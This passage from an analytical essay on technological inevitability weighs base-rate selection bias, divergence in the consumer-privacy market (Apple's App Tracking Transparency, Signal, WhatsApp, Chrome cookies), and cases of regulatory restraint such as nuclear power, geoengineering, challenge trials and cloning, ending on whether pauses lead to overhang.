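- **Survival against rivals.** Some technologically advanced states fell to less advanced neighbours, and counting only the survivors builds in survivorship bias.
- **A contribution to the Industrial Revolution.** Historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else caused it, so they can't agree on which earlier technologies mattered.

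He proposes to include societies in the comparison by default and then argue about how much weight each deserves. The best reason for caution comes from Heilbroner's later essay on determinism, which argues that the course of technology looks more accidental before capitalism because no market was guiding it. Maas replies that older societies also changed, and that slower change can make it easier to isolate the effects of one invention.

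The choice of historical comparisons should depend on the claim. If someone says that profit and competition force firms to adopt a technology, societies without competitive markets, such as Cahokia, can't test it. If the claim is that all societies climb the same tech tree, Cahokia is as relevant as the Aztecs. Barnett and colleagues make both claims, so they can't use the Aztecs as evidence of convergence and then dismiss other premodern societies that diverged.

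### How selection changes the base rate

An invented history shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Suppose that 100 technologies promised a gain that people recognised at the time. Within twenty years, 74 had spread to most of the firms that could use them, and the other 26 had not. Forty met organised opposition, and 24 of those spread anyway. Four researchers then study this history.

| How the researcher chooses cases | Cases | Adopted | Base rate of adoption |
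|---|---|---|---|
| Uses surviving records, which cover every adopted technology but only 4 of the others | 78 | 74 | 95% |
| Counts only the 10 most famous bans, 8 of which held | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Fixes the rule in advance: every technology with a recognised gain | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Fixes the rule in advance: every such technology that met organised opposition | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Everyone in the table has the facts right, but the first researcher left out most of the failures, and the second picked bans that became famous largely because they worked. The last two figures differ because they measure different things, and the 60 percent is the better guide when a new technology already faces serious opposition. The base rate also depends on how the outcome is defined. If only 30 of the 100 technologies had reached every firm, the base rate for a claim of universal adoption would be 30 percent.

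The real collections resemble the first two rows. Neither is a random sample, so neither gives a base rate by itself. People listed the telephone and the encryption controls because those cases show convergence, and Maas listed OGAS because it shows restraint. Merging the lists would not give a base rate either, because nobody knows what share of the relevant cases each list includes.

One counterexample from either collection can still refute a universal claim. The encryption case, for instance, disproves the claim that bans always hold.

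To estimate a rate, a tester needs a list made for another purpose before the outcomes were known. A government survey of promising inventions would do, such as *Technological Trends and National Policy*, published in the US in 1937. The tester could draw entries at random and have two people code each one separately. The list would miss whatever its compilers overlooked, so it is worth repeating the exercise with a second source, such as the bills a parliament debated in a given decade. If the two sources give 60 and 74 percent, the tester should report both.

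## Privacy products: divergence without a ban

The market for consumer privacy is a recent case in which the incentives were strong, people put their predictions in writing, and no government banned collecting user data to sell advertising. Most large internet companies did this in the early 2010s. The data was valuable and cheap to collect, and users seldom paid for privacy. A firm that collected less would earn less from each user than its rivals did, so it seemed that every consumer service would come to rely on surveillance for revenue.

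The security expert Bruce Schneier published a version of this view in a CNN column, *"Stalker Economy" Here to Stay*, on 20 November 2013. Schneier (2013) wrote that "all major websites run on advertising" and that they earn more when the advertising is more personal. He thought surveillance was so common because people like free things, companies keep privacy out of their users' minds, and winner-takes-all markets make it hard for alternatives to get started. His example of a struggling alternative was the search engine DuckDuckGo.

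Ethan Zuckerman of MIT wrote in 2014 that online advertising without surveillance was possible but hard to imagine, according to the summary in the Benton Institute's *The Internet's Original Sin*. A reply from the same month, *Is an ad-based business model the original sin of the web?*, questioned whether almost every web business had defaulted to advertising. Schneier still held his view in 2017, when he told the Harvard Gazette, in *On Internet Privacy, Be Very Afraid*, that many companies were constantly surveilling everyone.

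Schneier thought companies would have little reason to protect privacy while advertisers were their real customers. He wanted paying users and new laws to change that, so he was not a strict determinist. But the phrase "all major websites" was too strong even in 2013, when Wikipedia was among the most visited sites and ran on donations.

Testing his claim also requires a definition of "surveillance", which could mean anything from keeping a server log to following one person through thousands of apps. A workable definition is collecting more data about people than the service needs and using it to target advertising. The universal claim is then that every consumer service does this, and the majority claim is that the services with most of the users do.

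### Four companies that departed from the prediction

| Company | Main income | What it gave up | Size | What let it do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhones and other devices | Easy tracking across apps on its devices, mostly by other companies | Over 2.3 billion active devices in early 2025 | Profit on hardware |
| Signal | Donations | All advertising revenue | Tens of millions of users, by outside estimates | No shareholders, and a rich founding donor |
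| DuckDuckGo | Advertisements matched to the search | Revenue from profiles of its users | Under 1 percent of searches worldwide, about 2 percent in the United States | Searches that are valuable without a profile |
| Proton | Subscriptions | All advertising revenue | Over 100 million accounts in 2023 | Paying users who cover the cost of free ones |

Signal, a messaging app, gave up the most revenue per user. In 2023 it expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, or a dollar per user if it had 50 million users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took in about $165 billion in 2024 from some 3.3 billion daily users, or about $50 each. Signal could never have earned that much, because a messaging app has less room for advertisements than a news feed, but the comparison shows why an ordinary investor would have pressed it to sell advertisements. A non-profit foundation runs Signal,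 so it has no such investors. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, provided the first $50 million in 2018.

DuckDuckGo gave up less, because someone who searches for running shoes has already told the advertiser what matters most. It sells contextual advertising, which depends on what a person is looking at now rather than on past activity. The company says it has been profitable since 2014. But it relies on Microsoft for most of its advertisements, and in 2022 a researcher found that its browser let some Microsoft trackers run on other companies' websites because of its contract with Microsoft. DuckDuckGo changed this a few months later.

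Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, offers a basic service for free and charges for more storage and features. A non-profit foundation became its main shareholder in 2024, which makes it harder for a buyer to change this business model. Proton's 100 million accounts include dormant ones and multiple accounts held by the same person, so the figure can't be compared directly with Gmail's count of active users, which was already 1.5 billion in 2018.

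Apple is by far the largest of the four and the least clear case. About half of its revenue comes from iPhones, and it closed its advertising network, iAd, in 2016, so it had little to lose from restricting the trade in user data. It also kept a large income from other companies' advertising. Documents from the US antitrust case against Google show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, Safari.

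### How App Tracking Transparency changed tracking

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency in April 2021. Until then, an app could read an advertising identifier, a number unique to each iPhone, unless the owner had turned on a setting that blocked this. If someone saw an advertisement for shoes on Facebook and then bought them in the maker's app, both apps could send Facebook the same number, so Facebook knew that the advertisement had worked and could look for similar buyers. Since the change, an app has had to ask permission to track people across other companies' apps and websites, and it can't read the number if the owner refuses.

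Most people refused to let apps track them. The IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* cites figures from Adjust, a company that measures app advertising, which put consent at 16 percent in May 2021 and 25 percent in its report for 2022. Adjust's *Mobile app trends* (2026) puts it at 35 percent in early 2025 and 38 percent in early 2026. Consent for news and magazine apps rose from 18 to 26 percent over that year.

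These rates overstate how much tracking is possible. Adjust leaves out people who have switched off all tracking requests. Following a purchase from one app to another also requires consent in both. If people decided separately for each app, a 38 percent consent rate would allow tracking across only about 14 percent of pairs of apps (0.38 × 0.38). The true share is probably higher, because someone who agrees once is more likely to agree again.

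In *Goodbye Tracking?*, Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. They ran each app for 30 seconds on a test phone and recorded what it sent. Before the change, 26 percent of the apps transmitted the advertising identifier, and afterwards none did on a phone set to refuse tracking.

Yet the apps kept nearly all their tracking software, with an average of 3.7 tracking libraries (ready-made code from advertising and analytics companies) before the change and 3.6 after. They also contacted slightly more addresses belonging to tracking companies when first opened. Many still sent details such as the phone's model and language, which a company can combine to guess which phone sent them. Nine apps broke Apple's rules by using a shared identifier from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Kollnig and colleagues had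 no matching Android apps for comparison, so other causes could explain part of the change, but Apple's rule is the obvious reason that Apple's advertising identifier disappeared.

### What it cost advertisers and Meta

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The median cost of winning one more customer was $38.16 with data from other apps and websites, and the researchers estimated that it would rise 31 percent, to $49.93, without that data. The increase measures the value of the data, not the effect of Apple's policy, because some iPhone users still agreed to tracking and Meta had time to adapt.

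*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of the policy itself. It first compares Meta campaigns aimed at purchases, which depended on outside data, with campaigns by the same advertisers aimed only at clicks. The click-through rate of the purchase campaigns fell 37 percent relative to that of the click campaigns. The paper then compares online shops that had relied heavily on Meta advertising with shops that had not. Revenue at the shops that relied on Meta fell 8 to 40 percent relative to the others, depending on the method, and small firms bore most of the loss.

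That range is wide, and nobody can scale it up to a loss for the whole economy, because some customers whom the dependent shops failed to reach may have bought from the less dependent ones. That would widen the gap between the groups without reducing total sales. Aridor and colleagues also reported in an earlier draft that advertisers moved about 5 percentage points of their spending to Google, so part of the money that left one data-collecting company went to another.

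Meta's finance chief told investors in February 2022 that Apple's change would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta had an interest in blaming Apple, but the experiment suggests that a large loss was plausible. Meta's revenue fell by 1 percent in 2022, when it also faced a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok. Revenue then grew by 16 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2024, even though Meta depends on targeted advertising and had lost a major source of data.

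### The objection that privacy served Apple

Competition authorities in several countries have argued that Apple's rule favoured Apple. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), explained in its preliminary assessment that Apple defines tracking as combining data from different companies. Apple can therefore combine data from its App Store, accounts and devices without showing the same prompt, and it sells personalised advertisements in the App Store. Other companies' apps might have to show up to four consecutive consent requests, while Apple's own apps showed at most two.

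In their prompts, other companies had to ask about "tracking", while Apple asked about "personalised ads". The writer Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), points out that the button for refusing is at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps but at the bottom of the one for Apple's advertising.

France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over App Tracking Transparency. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* accepts that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but finds Apple's method neither necessary nor proportionate. Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice. The French data protection regulator had advised that small changes could fix this imbalance without weakening privacy protection. Apple appealed, and the court had not ruled on the merits by October 2026, according to Gupta's *Apple fined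 €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

Germany closed its case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple broke the law. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a raised-hand warning symbol from the prompt, and will give app publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. The agreement binds Apple only in Germany, but Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple maintains that the old prompt was clear and says that the German data protection authorities agree. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* (2026), the journalist Markus Reuter argues that the settlement, in a case newspaper publishers helped to bring, harms users by weakening a good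 warning.

Apple stood to profit if App Tracking Transparency led developers to replace advertisements with charges. PPC Land notes that Apple often takes a commission when users pay for apps but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue. Few apps made the switch. Kesler's *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency on App Monetization* compared more than 580,000 Apple apps with apps on Google's store. According to PPC Land's *Apple ATT shifted 0.07% of apps to paid downloads, four-year study finds*, the latest version of the study estimates that the policy raised the share of apps with an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in 10,000. The estimate for purchases inside apps was also tiny, and less reliable because the two stores were already following different trends.

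The second possible gain was in advertising, where the evidence is stronger. Six months after the change, the Financial Times published figures from the measurement company Branch on iPhone downloads that followed a click on an advertisement. Apple's search advertisements accounted for 58 percent of these downloads, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Some of that rise may not be real, because the new rule made it harder to credit downloads to other companies' advertisements.

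Apple also uses sensitive data in its own store. In *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store*, Leith (2026) recorded what one test iPhone in Ireland exchanged with Apple's servers. Searches for gay dating apps, prayer apps and a diabetes app determined which advertisements appeared, and the user could not opt out. Unlike DuckDuckGo, which also matches advertisements to searches, the App Store sent searches and clicks together with identifiers that Apple can link to a named account. Leith could observe what left the phone but not how Apple used it afterwards.

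App Tracking Transparency is a much better example of divergence than of restraint, if restraint means giving up a gain, because Apple gave up little and may have profited. Apple and Meta both wanted profit and dealt with many of the same people, but Apple made its money mainly by selling them phones and Meta by showing them ads. Anyone who listed "data is valuable" as an incentive common to both would have missed that Apple could earn more by making the data harder for others to get.

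### WhatsApp and Chrome

WhatsApp's founders disliked advertising and charged some users about a dollar a year. Facebook agreed to buy the company for about $19 billion in 2014. A simple reading of the incentives suggested that Facebook would soon mine people's messages to sell advertisements. But in April 2016, WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. It used a protocol designed by Signal's developers.

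Four months later, WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share phone numbers and other account data with Facebook, partly to improve advertising. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about whether it could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. WhatsApp now charges businesses to message their customers, and Facebook and Instagram sell advertisements that open a WhatsApp chat. In June 2025 Meta announced advertisements inside WhatsApp itself, in a tab separate from private chats. The company said it would target them using information such as city and language, not the content of messages.

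Someone who predicted in 2014 that WhatsApp would carry ads would have been right eleven years later, but wrong if they had also predicted that its owner would read messages to target those ads. Meta could afford to encrypt messages because it had other ways to make money from the app. WhatsApp also shows that a company can protect one kind of data completely and still collect another.

The reverse happened with Google's browser, Chrome, where a privacy measure that seemed certain never arrived. A third-party cookie is a small file that lets a company recognise the same person on many websites it doesn't own. Safari began blocking all such cookies by default in March 2020, and Firefox also restricted them. That January, Google had announced that Chrome would phase them out within two years. *Appendix J*, from the British competition authority (CMA), lists Google's project alongside App Tracking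 Transparency among a series of measures to protect privacy.

Google postponed the change three times. In July 2024 it dropped the plan in favour of letting users choose, in April 2025 it decided not to show them a new prompt, and that October it retired most of the tools it had built to replace cookies. By then much of the advertising industry had spent four years preparing for a "cookieless future". They had argued that it was inevitable because users wanted privacy, regulators were getting stricter, and rival browsers had already made the change.

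The argument left out the opposing incentives. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gets about three quarters of its revenue from advertising. Advertisers and publishers objected to the cost of the change. The CMA feared that the change would give Google an advantage, because Google has so much data of its own, and in 2022 Google agreed not to remove the cookies until the CMA's concerns had been met. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. Apple went ahead with its own rule despite a similar competition objection, but it did not depend on advertising.

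Whether blocking became the norm depends on whether you count browsers or users. Several browsers blocked third-party cookies, so the prediction that most major browsers would block them was roughly true. But the prediction that most people would have a browser that blocks them by default was false, because Chrome doesn't and it handles around two thirds of the world's browsing.

### Whether the exceptions changed the market

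Signal and Proton are enough to refute the claim that every consumer service would depend on surveillance for revenue, whether or not Apple counts as a counterexample. DuckDuckGo is another counterexample because it sells advertising without building profiles of its users.

The majority claim has been much more accurate. In search, social media and free apps, most people still use services that earn money from their data. Google handles about nine in ten searches worldwide, Meta's advertising has kept growing, and about 87 percent of the updated apps that Kollnig and colleagues examined contained at least one tracking library. The claim fails for the content of private messages, because WhatsApp encrypts the messages of its more than three billion users.

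These results do not settle whether the exceptions only served a niche. A holdout has changed the market, rather than just served its own customers differently, if its actions also change how people who never chose it are treated. Market share is a poor guide to whether this has happened, so a tester should compare what rivals' customers got before and after the holdout acted, then check what else might have caused any difference.

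By this test, DuckDuckGo and Proton have mostly served niches. Google stopped scanning Gmail messages to personalise advertising in 2017, but its paying business customers are a more likely cause than Proton, a much smaller rival. Google said the change brought the free service into line with the version it sold to businesses.

Signal has a small share of messaging, but it has affected far more people than its own users because WhatsApp uses its protocol. Signal had this effect by giving the technology away, not by taking enough customers to threaten its rivals. WhatsApp had other influences too. Apple had encrypted its own messages since 2011, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance made encryption more attractive to every large company. WhatsApp might have adopted some form of encryption without Signal, though probably later or less thoroughly.

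Apple changed what other companies could do on every iPhone, including phones whose owners had not thought about privacy when they bought them. It could do this because it sets the App Store's rules, and a developer that refused to comply would have lost access to iPhone users. Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that one private company seemed to have changed app privacy more than regulators had in years of work. European law had already required consent for most tracking, but many apps had ignored it.

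Apple's influence was weaker where it did not control access. Google announced a similar project for Android in 2022 and later abandoned most of it. Kesler (2025) and co-authors checked whether 852 apps on both companies' platforms accurately disclosed their sharing of device identifiers for advertising. About 40 percent did not, and those apps earned at least 10 percent more advertising revenue than they would have by complying. The disclosures were more accurate for Apple users than for Google users, but there was still a financial reward for collecting data.

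Germany's settlement will give some evidence of how much of Apple's effect came from the design of its prompt. The German prompt will lose the raised hand and the word "tracking". If consent then rises well above its previous level among German users, but does not rise in countries that keep the old prompt, many of the earlier refusals were a response to Apple's design. If consent in Germany hardly changes, people probably meant what they chose.

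## Technologies held back by law and professional norms

A regulated exception is a place or product where a law or an enforced professional norm blocks a choice that would otherwise be profitable. Signal and Proton differ because they gave up advertising revenue without a law requiring it. Anyone who cites a regulated exception against an inevitability argument has to show that someone gave up a gain and that the rule was the reason.

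The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, so the collection has the same selection bias as other such lists and gives no base rate. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases in detail. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

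| Technology | Who was tempted | Estimated value given up | What stopped them | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after local protests and accidents | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who oppose experiments | 1974 |
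| Human challenge trials | Drug companies and the boards that review research | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid | Review boards' caution | 1974 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the longer case studies don't always match them. Heninger's own calculation for nuclear power is tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone.

### Nuclear power in four countries

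The 1973 oil crisis gave every oil importer a reason to build reactors. The French government launched a huge programme without public or parliamentary debate, and reactors came to supply about 70 percent of the country's electricity. France also had large protests, but they achieved much less than protests elsewhere, according to Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

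Italians voted on nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. The anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 percent of the vote on each of three questions, and Italy closed all four of its reactors by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost over €50 billion, and began planning new reactors. In 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan.

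Italy's parliament reopened the question of nuclear power in September 2026. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the government now has a year to write rules on licensing, safety and waste. The law doesn't authorise any reactor, and construction is still years away. In a June 2026 survey, about 55 percent of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant, and support was highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

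Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from reactors before Fukushima. Angela Merkel's government closed eight of them in 2011 and set a 2022 deadline for the rest, and the last three shut in April 2023. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers asked the government to allow a restart (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). They call it technically feasible but concede that the plants' operators have no interest in it under current rules. Experts in the economics ministry doubt that small reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). In late November other experts were still calling for a change of course (Euronews, *Kernenergie*, 2026).

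The United States never decided to abandon nuclear power, which supplies about 20 percent of its electricity. But its safety rules grew stricter and often changed while plants were being built. Reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost 9 times as much as those started in the 1960s. Only two reactors started since 1978 have entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Heninger could not tell whether the regulator had no reason to care about new plants or whether activists had deliberately used the rules to stop them.

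That barrier is now weakening, partly because of AI. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes nuclear regulation being undermined in the service of AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the nuclear revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power. Other countries are still moving in opposite directions. Also in May 2025, Belgium repealed its plan to phase out nuclear power and Taiwan closed its last reactor.

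A forecaster who argued in 1974 that the oil crisis would push every large importer into nuclear power would have been right about France and wrong about Italy. It is harder to say how much Italy and the others gave up. For the United States, Heninger supposes that a fifth of the 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity used each year moves from coal to nuclear, saving $20 per megawatt-hour, or $16 billion a year (0.8 billion × 20). Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths, and lower emissions would avoid about $30 billion of climate damage.

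Most of the estimated benefit comes from assuming that the reactors would replace coal. If they replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be roughly zero, with about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage avoided. Gas is becoming the more relevant comparison, since coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 percent between 2010 and 2022. The assumed price of nuclear power is also optimistic. Heninger calculates it in two ways, one of which starts from $150 per megawatt-hour, 80 percent of it for construction, and divides the construction part by four to match South Korea. The result is $60 (150 × 0.2 + 150 × 0.8 ÷ 4), but nobody knows whether American builders could achieve that under any rules.

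Germany's loss is easier to estimate because its reactors already existed. Heninger cites a study of the closure of half of them, which estimated the extra operating costs at $1.6 billion a year and the climate damage at $1.8 billion, with 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The study valued the avoided nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion.

### Geoengineering

The form of geoengineering that Heninger studied would cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In his second case study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), he puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Side effects, such as lower solar power output and possibly slower crop growth, might cost up to $100 billion a year more.

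No single actor would receive most of that benefit. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year after costs, which is at most 1 percent of the global figure. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply with levees. An oil company might protect its market but could lose customers in the backlash.

Scientists held solar geoengineering back at the research stage. Until 2006, publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing over 50 papers a year. But most climate scientists still opposed the idea, so government agencies rarely funded it, and environmental groups helped stop both of the outdoor experiments attempted between 2010 and 2023. Governments then declined to use the technology because nobody had done the experiments needed to measure its risks.

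This kind of restraint depends on researchers needing grants and their colleagues' respect, and a company with private investors needs neither. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present the technology as a potential emergency remedy. CleanTechnica (2026), which strongly opposes it, criticizes companies such as Stardust for developing it for profit with no legal duty to accept public scrutiny. The taboo may therefore have lasted only while universities were the main places to do the work.

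### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some volunteers and wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they infect the volunteers deliberately, so they get an answer sooner and with fewer people. Nearly 40,000 people volunteered for covid challenge trials. The first one began in Britain, after several vaccines had passed ordinary trials.

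Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The upper figure is eight times the lower one, so the range reflects only uncertainty about the number of months. If each person who died lost ten years of life, the estimate would equal 72,000 to 576,000 deaths prevented, somewhat fewer than AI Impacts suggests.

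Since 1974, American researchers have needed approval from institutional review boards, committees that review studies on people. *United Kingdom Begins First COVID-19 Human Challenge Study* quotes an executive at a large review company who expected boards to be "very reluctant" to approve a covid trial without some protection, such as a weakened strain of the virus. Ordinary people seem to have been less worried, since *Study Results Show Public Support for Alternative Vaccine Design* reports that they favoured faster methods.

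The boards do allow some challenge trials. Researchers around the world ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, usually with diseases that doctors could treat or that go away on their own. The exception was a new and sometimes fatal disease, for which speed also had the most value.

### Human cloning

Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. A company called Clonaid claimed in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but never proved it.

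Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, but no binding global treaty does. After four years of debate, the United Nations General Assembly settled in 2005 for a nonbinding declaration, with 84 votes for, 34 against and 37 abstentions. Many of the countries that voted no also opposed cloning babies, but wanted to let scientists clone embryos for medical research. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) attributes the failure of international governance to disagreement over ethics. National laws and medical norms seem to have been enough to hold reproductive cloning back without a treaty.

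Laws and professional norms against human cloning didn't have much market pressure to hold back, however. Most people who want a child and can't conceive have other options, such as fertility treatment or a donor. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so a clinic would have to expect many failed pregnancies. Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think we can learn relatively little from the case, and the evidence supports them on this point.

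A related case shows that one person can break a norm. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, the result of a project that violated Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the project and did not stop it. The scientist later received a three-year prison sentence. The case made true the existence claim that someone would edit babies' genes, but it is poor evidence that clinics would ever offer the procedure.

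### Prescription drug advertising

Advertising prescription drugs to patients is a better test of what law can do, because the same companies sell the same products in countries that allow the advertising and countries that ban it. Among rich countries, only the United States and New Zealand fully allow it. The European Union has banned it since 1992. Television advertisements became practical in the United States in 1997, when the drug regulator let companies state only the main risks and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. Spending on advertisements for prescription drugs rose from about $1.3 billion that year to about $6 billion in 2016.

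The French company Sanofi advertises its eczema drug Dupixent on American television but can't do so in France. Sanofi wants profit equally in both countries, so the law is the obvious explanation. Companies can partly get around such bans. In Europe they run campaigns about a disease without naming a drug, and they market heavily to doctors. In Canada an advertisement can name a drug or discuss the illness, but not both.

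Every large drug company may well advertise to patients somewhere, but it would be false to claim that most patients in rich countries see such advertisements, because only about a quarter of the people in OECD countries live in the two places that allow them. Regional limits on the use of chatbot data can divide a market in the same way.

### How the rules hold

Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, and few people notice the benefits of a product that never appeared. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa gives this as one reason regulators can block technologies worth billions. Suppose a trial has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives and a 10 percent chance of killing 50 people. On average, it saves 90 lives and kills 5 people. If the reviewers take all the blame for the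 deaths but get only 5 percent of the credit for the lives saved, approval is worth 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 to them, so they refuse.

Professions can also exclude people who break their rules, which many fear more than a fine. Korzekwa imagines Pfizer infecting volunteers with covid in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, and suspects that the company would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. A company therefore has reason to obey even when breaking the rule would be profitable in the short run.

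Accidents can turn opinion against a whole technology. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, yet the accident ended nuclear power in Germany, though not in France or the United States. Germany already had an anti-nuclear movement ready to use the news. The movement had grown out of a local protest at Wyhl and helped to create the Green Party. Korzekwa is unsure whether such events cause the opposition or mainly give existing opponents a memorable example. The comparison between countries suggests that an accident has little effect without an organised movement.

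Finally, a ban on using a technology can keep it expensive. The cost of making something often falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If it falls by 20 percent, ten doublings reduce the cost to 11 percent of its starting level, but if production stops after three doublings, the cost is still at 51 percent. Korzekwa thinks something like this happened to nuclear power from about 1970, when rules and protests reduced the number of plants, which slowed the learning that would have made later ones cheaper and safer. High costs then became a further reason not to build. This may be why Italy's new law will attract few investors, as one energy adviser told the Associated Press.

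### Whether anyone gave up a gain

Korzekwa thinks the best reason to doubt these cases is that no single actor could have collected most of the value, so it is unclear whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Pfizer and Moderna, for example, might have earned little extra from selling their vaccines two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. The objection is strong for challenge trials and geoengineering, where even a large country would get only a small share of the value. A government has some reason to value its citizens' health, but it can't keep the savings as profit the way a company would.

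The objection is much weaker for German reactors. Heninger cites an American estimate that it costs $29 per megawatt-hour to keep an existing reactor running, compared with at least $44 for electricity from gas. If German costs were similar, the owners lost money by closing the reactors. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. The objection is also weak for drug advertising, since companies would be unlikely to spend billions on it in the United States if they expected no return.

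Another objection is that people gave up these technologies only because they had substitutes. Barnett and colleagues explain nuclear power this way, and there is a lot of truth in it. Germany had coal and gas. Italians refused to have reactors in Italy but still use nuclear power, because the country is one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' reactors. Drug companies can still advertise to doctors. *A bioethical case against using human challenge trials for COVID-19* (2021) argues that ordinary trials were a better method than challenge trials and had already produced several vaccines at unprecedented speed.

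But a substitute can be worse than the technology it replaces. If Heninger's figures are right, Germany's substitutes cost billions of dollars and killed about a thousand people a year, and the country accepted that for over a decade. The advantage given up is the difference between the technology and the next best option. For new American reactors, that advantage may be close to zero, because Heninger's optimistic price of $60 is within his $40–70 range for gas. For reactors that were already running, it was large. The substitutes objection therefore explains why restraint was tolerable, but it doesn't show that countries gave up nothing, so it can't support a claim that people never give up a real advantage.

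### Whether a pause is only a delay

Even a long ban may only postpone an outcome. Italy has gone 36 years without a nuclear reactor and might still build one. This objection would be more serious if a technology caught up to where it would have been as soon as a ban ended, because then the pause would have changed very little. People who worry about pausing AI call this an overhang. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers could train much stronger systems as soon as it ended.

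AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases of steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a car took the record with a jet engine, a technology the war had helped to develop for aircraft. The record then rose very fast for two years, but didn't quite reach the old trend and soon stalled again.

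Optical cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but engineers caused that pause themselves, because the next design needed three changes at once. American Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely. There are no good figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after it, but people drank less afterwards, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why paused technologies rarely catch up. Temporary bans often become permanent or give way to strict rules. In 1974, for example, biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the guidelines that replaced the halt were stricter than anything before it. Investors and talented people also move to other fields. If the paused technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too. Even advocates of looser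 rules for nuclear power hope only to make reactors ten times cheaper, although costs were falling so fast in the mid-1960s that a full return to the trend would make them about a million times cheaper than today.

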